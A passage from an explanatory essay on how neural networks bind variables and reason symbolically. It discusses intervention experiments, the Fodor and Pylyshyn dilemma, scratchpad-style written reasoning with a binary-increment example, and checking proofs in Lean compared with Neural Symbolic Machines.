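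Some of this evidence is about procedures more than binding. The path-finding network's limit, for example, doesn't count against binding, because a program that runs out of time after five steps has still bound its variables. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues changed the answer as predicted in 92% of attempts when they swapped the part of the vector that represented a number, and in 87% when they swapped the part that represented a variable's name. The network was over 99.9% accurate, so many of the failures probably came from an imperfect choice of which components of the vector to swap.

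The results therefore give good evidence of variable binding on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the binding is exact. A stricter test would increase the number of variables, or make their values more alike, and measure whether the values start to mix.

These findings also bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Yang and colleagues think both sides were partly right, because networks don't need built-in symbols to reason abstractly but seem to succeed by developing their own. Fodor and Pylyshyn could call that an implementation of a symbol system. However, Li and Webb's networks learned their symbols from varied examples, and the dilemma leaves that learning largely unexplained.

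### Writing the symbols down

A model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing out its intermediate results. Brinkmann and colleagues note that written reasoning would let their network spread the steps over many tokens. In its strictest form, the reasoning resembles a Turing machine's tape. To add 1 to the binary number 1011, a model could write:

```text
101[1]
10[1]0
1[0]00
1100
```

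The brackets mark the current digit. If it is 1, the next line changes it to 0 and moves the brackets left. If it is 0, the next line changes it to 1 and the work is finished. Each line depends only on the line before, and the same rule works for numbers of any length. The model writes a new copy of the tape on each line, so it doesn't have to erase anything.

But copying a tape of 1,000 digits at each of 1,000 steps would take about a million digits of text. The model could write only the digit that changes, but it would then have to find the latest entry for each position, just as it has to find the latest value of x. It can also copy a digit wrongly, because a neural network is still carrying out the rules. Faria and Candido Junior trained small transformers on worked answers, and the models still failed on many inputs longer than those in training. Also, nothing forces the final answer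 to depend on the written steps.

Ordinary software removes the copying errors. A model can write a Python program for the sum, and an interpreter will run it exactly. For mathematics, it can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. This is a very short example:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the claim that the order of addition doesn't matter for natural numbers, and the part after it is the proof. If the proof used the rule for multiplication instead, Lean would reject it.

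The division of work is similar to that in a Neural Symbolic Machine, but the software has a different job:

| | Neural Symbolic Machine | Language model with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What the network writes | A program of up to three expressions | A formal statement and its proof |
| What the software does | Runs the program to find the answer | Checks a proof that already exists |
| What the software guarantees | The answer follows from the program and the data | The statement follows from Lean's rules and the stated assumptions |
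| What a person still has to check | Whether the program fits the question | Whether the statement fits the original problem |

The last row corresponds to the spurious program. Someone might want a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement might mistakenly have "positive numbers" in place of "primes". Lean would accept a correct proof of this much easier statement. A person can find the mistake by reading the statement, without following the proof.

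Unlike a Neural Symbolic Machine's network, a language model can read a program's output or Lean's error messages as more text and revise what it wrote. It can also write loops, conditions and new definitions, which the 2016 system's four functions did not allow.
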